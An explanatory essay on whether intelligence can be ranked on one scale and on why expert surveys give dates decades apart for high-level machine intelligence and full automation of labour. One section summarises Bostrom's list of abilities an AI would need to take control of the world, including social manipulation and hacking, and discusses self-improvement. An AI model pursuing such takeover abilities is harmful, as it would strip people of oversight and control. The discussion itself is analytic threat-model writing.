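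Yudkowsky wanted to show that Einstein is not close to the limit of what is possible. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and that a chimpanzee could not tell them apart. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

The diagram leaves distance along the line undefined. Yudkowsky writes of distance in "the space of brain designs", but a commenter in Overcoming Bias' *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?* points out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. By that standard, the mouse is close to Einstein too. If Hofstadter was thinking of achievements in physics, he and Yudkowsky were measuring different things and could both be right.

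The line also combines the claim that there is a lot of room above human ability with the claim that all minds fall in a single order. Yudkowsky's warning depends only on the first claim. The second fits the models of 2026 badly, because their abilities are uneven across tasks.

### Kelly's argument

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, attacked the single order in 2017 in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. The relevant part of his essay comes to this:

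1. Intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, and a mind can be strong in one and weak in another.
2. No known measure puts different minds in one order across all of them.
3. Every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything cannot do each thing as well as a specialised one.
4. Therefore no single machine will do everything better than people do.
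5. Therefore "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

For the first two steps, Kelly relies mainly on animals. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody has managed to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. For the trade-offs, he compares a general mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs but none very well. He adds that two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He thinks the trade-offs apply to human minds too, and had already written in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015) that human intelligence occupies "only a small corner" of the possible kinds. He expects AI to produce hundreds of new kinds of mind that are "extra-human" instead of superhuman, though he concedes that he could be wrong.

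The last step does not follow from the one before it and even conflicts with it. Kelly has to know what doing everything better than people would mean to predict that no machine will do it. He can say "smarter than humans" is meaningless, or that it is meaningful and no machine will ever qualify, but not both. The second position is easier to defend, and it depends entirely on the trade-offs.

### Better at everything

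In CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten uses baseball to answer the objection that comparing many-dimensional intelligences is meaningless. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is a far better player than Felten because they all beat him at every one of these skills. This kind of comparison, called dominance, doesn't require combining the skills into a single scale or deciding how much weight each deserves. Felten accepts that machine intelligence may always have many dimensions, in which case he expects machines to pass people gradually, in one ability after another.

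A commenter replied that the component skills of centre field are well known, but those of intelligence are not. The objection is reasonable because dominance still requires a list of abilities, and even a superb machine is unlikely to achieve strict dominance over a long enough list. Suppose a machine has a 99 percent chance of beating people at each ability, independently of the others. Its chance of beating them at every ability is 90 percent for a list of 10, 37 percent for a list of 100, and about 1 in 23,000 for a list of 1,000.

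Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for intelligence to have many dimensions. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* quotes it as requiring a system to exceed human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This permits a few exceptions, and someone has to decide which domains are of interest, so the definition is meaningful but vague in borderline cases.

The parody *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) makes the same logical point by giving seven arguments that no machine could be larger than a person. One is that "human-level largeness" might refer to height, weight, volume or countless other measures, so the idea of a larger-than-human machine makes no sense. This argument has the same structure as Kelly's, although the parody appeared shortly before his essay. It fails because a container ship is larger than a person by any sensible measure,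 even though a tall, light ladder is neither clearly larger nor clearly smaller than a person.

The parody is less effective against the argument from trade-offs. Geometry links measures of size, so doubling a machine's height without changing its shape multiplies its surface area by four and its volume by eight. Nothing comparable guarantees that a system with twice the memory will have better judgement. Whether machines' abilities rise together is an empirical question, and the parody's analogy with size assumes that they do.

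### Whether trade-offs protect people

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence is a free lunch* calls Kelly's objections "pretty sensible" and makes the complaint about trade-offs in its title. Engineers face such trade-offs mostly when resources are fixed. Suppose a person has 100 units of some mental resource, 60 for memory and 40 for reasoning, and each unit adds a point of ability. A general machine with 300 units could put 150 into each. It would lose at memory to a specialised machine that put all 300 there, as Kelly says, but it would still beat the person at both. Kelly compares general machines with specialised ones, whereas a superintelligence only has to beat people, who are generalists.

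Machines' resources are also growing much faster than people's. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective computation grows about tenfold a year. They get this figure by multiplying yearly gains of about 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from more efficient algorithms.

Kelly's claim about "no single machine" also depends on what counts as one machine. He grants that industrial machines as a class outperform people physically. A set of specialised AI systems that passes each task to the right member could outperform them mentally. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky sees little practical difference between one agent and a hundred if they act coherently. But deciding which specialist to use and whether its answer is good enough takes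 judgement, and the models of 2026 have done badly at that.

Extra resources do not remove every trade-off. GPT-4 lost points on the faux pas test because it was too cautious to commit to an answer, but a bolder system would give more wrong answers when the evidence was poor. A system could avoid this trade-off by recognising when to be bold, but that again requires judgement. Such trade-offs could keep a machine from dominating people on every dimension for a long time, although nobody has shown that they must.

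### Chollet and the no-free-lunch theorem

In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, the creator of ARC-AGI, supports the argument from specialisation with the "no free lunch" theorem. The theorem states that no problem-solving method does better than random chance on average across all possible problems. Chollet concludes that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He argues that human intelligence is specialised for living as a human, just as an octopus's is for living as an octopus.

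Yudkowsky replies that "all possible problems" includes an enormous number with no pattern at all, which hardly resemble the world people live in. He illustrates this with methods for predicting a series of coin flips. A very narrow method always assumes the same chance of heads. A more general one, Laplace's rule of succession, learns the chance from experience. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a chance of heads of

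(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for example, the chance of heads is 5/6. A person can do even better by spotting repeated sequences. The table shows how often three methods based on his examples would guess correctly in the long run.

| Method | Heads 73% of the time | Heads 7% of the time | Heads, tails, tails, repeated | No pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess heads | 73% | 7% | 33% | 50% |
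| Learn which side is more common | 73% | 93% | 67% | 50% |
| Also look for repeated sequences | 73% | 93% | 100% | 50% |

Each method dominates the one above it. The theorem still holds, because if every possible series of flips is equally likely, almost all series look like the last column. More general methods need some flips to learn what a specialised method may have built in, but Yudkowsky considers this disadvantage small.

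That refutes the argument from the theorem against general intelligence, but a coin is a very simple environment. Chollet also makes the more practical claim that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his own summary, which says that people's environment now limits their intelligence more than their brains do. He points out that children who grow up without human society do not develop normal human abilities.

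Yudkowsky answers that people can work on the Moon and octopuses can't, so human intelligence is not tied closely to one environment. He also mentions AlphaGo Zero, which became far better than any human at Go by playing against itself for three days, without using centuries of human games. Go suits his argument unusually well, because a computer can simulate it perfectly and can always determine who won. But Kelly writes that physicists who were "1,000 times smarter" would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. The environment may therefore limit how fast a superintelligence could make discoveries, especially in experimental science, but this does not prevent one from existing.

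### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis had a similar dispute in December 2025, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". People use the term for human-level intelligence, he argued, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to those who have it. His example was chess, at which "we suck" because people lack the memory to search through many possible moves. He had made the same point in an earlier talk in Paris, in which he called human intelligence "quite specialized", according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*

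Hassabis called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and AI foundation models are approximate examples. He found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

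The theoretical part of this reply is too weak, because an old home computer could also run any program with unlimited time and memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Kelly had already objected to such arguments because real minds have limited time. Hassabis's point about what people have actually invented is much better, because it is evidence of a very wide range of abilities, even if people learn some things slowly and badly.

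The two men are partly answering different questions, since LeCun is talking about how well people perform and Hassabis about how much they can learn. Neither position rules out superintelligence. If people are as specialised as LeCun thinks, machines should be able to surpass them easily in many abilities. LeCun evidently expects this to happen, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* reports that he and his co-authors reject AGI as a goal and propose a superhuman one instead.

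His chess example also helps answer Kelly's question of what evidence there is that people are not already at the limit of intelligence, since in chess they plainly are not. Chollet has since argued for a limit in a different way. In a remark quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet says that intelligence is a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound, so improving it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further work makes little difference. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a quantity like height but thinks the remark is mostly wrong. Even if Chollet is right about the ratio, a limit on how efficiently a system learns would not limit its speed, memory or the number of copies running at once.

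### Abilities that bring power

The computer scientist Stuart Russell accepts that a machine could exceed people in every relevant dimension, but he does not think his case depends on this. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to chimpanzees, which survive only because people let them.

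Kelly could accept that conclusion and still object to the word "smarter", but the word would not matter much, because one species can have another at its mercy without being better at every kind of thinking. Chollet's point about culture suggests a better reply. One person alone in a forest has no great advantage over a chimpanzee, because human power comes from tools, cooperation and accumulated knowledge. But an AI system would not start from nothing, because its training gives it much of the knowledge people have written down.

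Bostrom identifies six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world, and calls them cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on them, lists strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. He expects AI systems to have very uneven skills, but thinks one strong skill could produce others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research might build the social skills it lacked.

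This shortens the list of abilities considerably, so failures at mazes or word counts would offer little protection. But strategy requires a system to judge whether a plan is working. A commenter on *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* suggests that uneven abilities could make AI safer if dangerous systems sometimes made serious errors of judgement. That protection would last only until someone, or the system itself, fixed the weakness.

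### An intelligence explosion without a measure of intelligence

The idea that one ability could produce the rest is older than Bostrom's book. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a still better machine, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Stated this way, the argument seems to depend on the single scale that Kelly rejects.

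The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates it without one. He replaces intelligence with two specific capacities. G, such as programming ability, helps a system to create other systems with more G. H is something people care about, such as the ability to do science. If G′(x) is the highest level of G that system x can give to a system it creates, G has to satisfy two conditions. People must be able to create a system with more G than they have, and for any two systems a and b descended from that work, whenever G(a) > G(b),

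G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b)

A gain in G must bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create G. Suppose people have a programming ability of 100 and can build a system with an ability of 110. That system is 10 percent better, so it can build one with at least 121. After 49 such steps, the latest system's ability is more than 100 times the human level.

H only has to follow G loosely. For any level of H, there must be some level of G that guarantees it. If H rose by one point with every tenfold increase in G, it would meet this condition, but a hundredfold increase in programming ability would raise H by only two points. Chalmers says the link is more plausible for science than for happiness, and that how far different capacities will rise together is an open question. He adds that G need not improve H directly if it improves the ability to create systems with H.

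The restatement answers the objection that intelligence has no single dimension, but it still needs a scale on which ratios of G are meaningful, and programming test scores do not provide one. Chalmers concedes a version of this problem for intelligence itself. He writes that if the argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as its logarithm. He therefore limits the argument to measures that match people's intuitions about intelligence, and relying on those intuitions brings back some of Kelly's doubt.

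The proportional gain is also a strong assumption. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 percent improvement leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if the steps continued forever, the total gain would never exceed about 21 percent. He thinks this is less likely than an explosion, because small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they build. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that Chalmers and Bostrom have not adequately supported such assumptions about growth. Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method, and the models of 2026 recovered little of the gain people had achieved. This result supports Thorstad's position for those models, but it is weaker evidence about models that are better at research.

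Chalmers considers a lack of motivation the most likely obstacle to superintelligence. People might decide not to build more capable systems, or the systems might decline to build their successors. Neither reason depends on how many dimensions intelligence has.

### What "a thousand times smarter" could mean

Kelly's criticism works best against claims about how much smarter an AI could be. People sometimes imagine a future AI with an IQ of 10,000, the kind of claim Chollet mocked. On the usual scale, the best of eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. A score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, and no human population could give that score a meaning. "A thousand times smarter" is no clearer unless the speaker means something measurable, such as a thousand times faster or a thousand copies working at once. Speed and numbers can matter a great deal, but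 they are not the same as the ability that distinguished Newton from a clerk.

Superintelligence can be defined without such multiples. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a system more capable than large organisations of people across a very broad range of tasks, which requires the system to be better but not by any particular amount. This standard is harder to meet than outperforming any one person, because the system would have to compete with all the specialists a large organisation can employ, such as a chemist, a lawyer and a good editor. Kelly's trade-offs would therefore be a more serious obstacle.

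In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that what matters about AI is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and who controls it. Modern people can alter the climate although their brains hardly differ from those of their ancestors, so a large increase in power does not require a large increase in intelligence. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains a diagram in the essay that contrasts their view with the superintelligence view, in which greater capability leads more or less inevitably to greater power, so safety depends on keeping control of very powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation help determine how much power a capable system gets.

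Their question about power has practical advantages. An inspector can find out which bank accounts, computers and machines an AI system can use, and who can cut it off, without settling whether the system is smarter than a person. But power has many dimensions too, and a system can use its capabilities to get it. A system good enough at hacking or persuasion might gain access that no institution had given it, so an assessment of power would still need separate scores for those abilities.

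## Why forecasts of human-level AI and of full automation differ

Forecasts of "human-level" AI depend on what the forecaster means by "human level". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One group of respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047. Another gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every job better than people by 2116, which is 69 years later even though the two events sound almost the same.

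### Two definitions that seem to describe one event

The survey defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when machines can outperform human workers at every task, without help and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were asked to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it.

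A surgeon reads scans, operates and decides when an operation would do more harm than good. If machines can do all of these tasks better and more cheaply, they can do the surgeon's job. Deciding what to do next is also a task, so HLMI includes it.

HLMI therefore implies FAOL. The reverse is less clear, because some tasks, such as remembering where one left one's own keys, belong to no occupation. FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI and be at least as probable by any given year, but survey respondents expected it later and thought it less probable.

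### Three rounds of the survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of those contacted, 352 (21 percent) responded. The 2022 round drew on the same two conferences and had 738 respondents. The 2023 round added four publication venues and offered $50 for taking part, and 15 percent of those contacted responded.

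| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap between the 50% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

To keep the survey short, the researchers randomly gave each person only some of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the FAOL group was by chance more sceptical about AI, especially as the gap appeared in all three rounds. It also means respondents did not have to reconcile the two dates.

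### How the researchers asked and pooled

Half the respondents answered questions with fixed probabilities, such as how many years it would be until HLMI had a 50 percent chance of existing. The other half answered questions with fixed years, such as how likely HLMI was within 20 years. Both formats should reveal the same belief, but fixed years produced later forecasts. In 2023, the pooled forecast for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years.

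Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve of rising probability over time to each person's answers, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The 50 percent date is the year in which that average reaches 50 percent.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and published the answers as they stood before any fitting or pooling. The table shows the median answers.

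| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The gap is large in every row, so neither the way of asking nor the pooling created it. (The last row compares different periods because of a mistake in the 2016 survey, which the researchers kept so that the rounds would match.)

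Pooling does help explain why the FAOL date moves so much between rounds. Adamczewski found that opinion on FAOL was extremely polarised, with many people's fitted curves showing a probability near zero by 2080 or 2100 and many others' showing one near 100 percent. Suppose that four experts in ten are certain FAOL will be feasible by 2060 and six are certain it won't be until after 2150. The average stays at 40 percent for 90 years, so the 50 percent date falls after 2150. If two of the six come to agree with the four, that date moves to 2060 or earlier.

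### Testing the explanations

People may picture short, separate tasks when they read about HLMI and a whole career when they read about FAOL. The questions on single occupations support this, because the contradiction appears even when respondents consider one job at a time. Before the FAOL question, they estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers. In 2016, the 50 percent date for AI researchers was 80 years away among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 among those from Asia and 124 among those from North America, compared with 45 years for HLMI across the whole sample. In 2023, the dates for surgeons and AI researchers were both later than the date for HLMI.

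The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) suggests that respondents may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. That could explain the late date for surgeons, but AI research involves hardly any physical work. In 2016 respondents expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers within 10 to 13 years.

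Another possible explanation is that respondents thought some occupations require a human being, even though they were told to ignore this. But when the survey asked them to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49. Most people apparently chose jobs they considered difficult, including their own, rather than jobs such as priest or judge, where people might insist on a human.

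Naming that occupation could have affected the forecasts. Respondents also had to estimate when it would be automated, and anyone who had just given a date 100 years away could not consistently give an earlier one for all occupations. People who received the HLMI question did not first have to think of the hardest task. This difference could explain much of the gap between the dates for AI researchers and for FAOL. It explains the late date for AI researchers less well, although people who have just estimated a date for automating truck driving may feel that a harder job should come much later.

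Respondents may also have forecast when employers would adopt full automation instead of when it would become feasible. Even a specialist review of such forecasts makes this mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the FAOL question as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question explicitly excludes deployment. The survey did not ask respondents how they understood the question, so nobody knows how many misread it in this way.

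Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so people who expected a war or a ban on AI research would have given FAOL a later date. But for this to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to put the chance of such a disruption above 50 percent, which is possible but seems high. With fixed years, the average answer was a 55 percent chance of HLMI within 40 years and a 25 percent chance of FAOL within 50. If the clause were the only difference between the questions, the chance of avoiding disruption could be at most 25/55, or about 45 percent.

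The data can rule out question format and pooling as explanations, and they make physical work and the need for a human unlikely as main explanations. They cannot separate the effect of the word "occupation" from that of the preceding questions, because respondents saw either both or neither. A future survey could separate these effects by asking one random group only the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), and another the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after a list of hard tasks.

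Taken literally, the two dates describe a strange future in which AI does AI research better and more cheaply than people for about two generations before full automation becomes possible, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey*. In the survey's third method, respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human level since they joined it. At a constant rate of progress, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is only a rough check, because human level in half the areas does not mean human level in everything.

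### Newer surveys with other thresholds

AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey mentions a fourth round in 2024 and says its results will be available soon. In early 2026, the review of forecasts still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey.

In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers forecast when machines would collectively do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Their median forecast for a 50 percent chance was 2060, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). This threshold is much easier to meet than HLMI, which allows no exceptions, so the date should be earlier, but it is almost the same as the HLMI dates from 2016 and 2022. The comparison is rough because the samples differed. Researchers' dates for HLMI and full automation, by contrast, are decades apart, although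 the difference between those two definitions apparently should not matter.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80 percent gives an overall chance of 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, which puts the even chance in the late 2050s.

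This definition is also about occupations, yet its date is about 60 years earlier than the one for FAOL. Opinion had probably moved since 2023, and the definition leaves out physical work. But the result suggests that the word "occupation" does not by itself push forecasts into the next century, so the earlier questions in the FAOL series are a more likely cause of the late FAOL dates.

| Survey | What machines have to do | Date of a 50% chance |
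|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | More than 90% of paid tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 (HLMI) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 (FAOL) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

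If an AI system's abilities were even by human standards, it would pass most of these thresholds at about the same time. A jagged system could do 90 percent of paid tasks better than the median worker decades before it could do the last one. A forecaster who expects AI to stay jagged therefore has a good reason to give the thresholds very different dates. But jaggedness does not explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because HLMI already requires a system to be better at every task. In November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 percent (provisionally 65). Minimal AGI is a lower threshold than HLMI, so his estimate does not directly contradict a date of 2047 for HLMI.

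Progress on separate tasks can also make the automation of whole jobs look closer than it is. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of how well models did text-based tasks from real occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in mid-2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 models will do most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97 percent of the time. This standard is lower than the one for HLMI, which requires work better than a person's. And if a project requires ten such tasks and failures are independent, a model that succeeds at each task 90 percent of the time has only a 35 percent chance of completing all ten without a failure.

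Readers usually see only one of these dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Seven reported its HLMI or FAOL date, and six of those gave only HLMI. He recommends combining the two sets of answers, which gives 2073 as the year by which the chance reaches 50 percent. Combining them makes sense if both wordings are imperfect measures of one belief, but not if respondents pictured two different events, because the 2073 date would then forecast neither event.

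### How the forecasts have fared

These dates reflect what researchers believed when they answered, and some already look far too late. In 2023, they gave AI a 50 percent chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found a proof for one of those prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. In November, Levent Alpöge published a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Claude. Both came about 24 years before the forecast date, though the Riemann proof may not count because the survey required a solution without further human input.

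The same researchers expected AI to be able to write a machine-learning paper good enough for a leading conference by 2042, eight years before it solved such a problem. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues in 2026, both of the agents' papers were clearly rejected. Two papers are a small sample, but the researchers seem to have been wrong about the order as well as the speed. Their order was reasonable for people, since far more people publish conference papers than settle famous conjectures.

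Forecasters did not derive their general forecasts from forecasts of particular tasks either. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for the same 32 tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, while the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier by 13 years and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) by 48. Compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later, even though the date for HLMI had moved earlier.

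Experts have recently underestimated progress on some benchmarks too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 33 percent on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, although the problems change over time and later sets may be harder.

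Accurate benchmark forecasts do not settle when human-level AI will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey whose participants had a median date of 2030 for machines that beat people at every cognitive task. Their combined forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were about right, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that participants who expected such machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when machines will be able to do the last few tasks.
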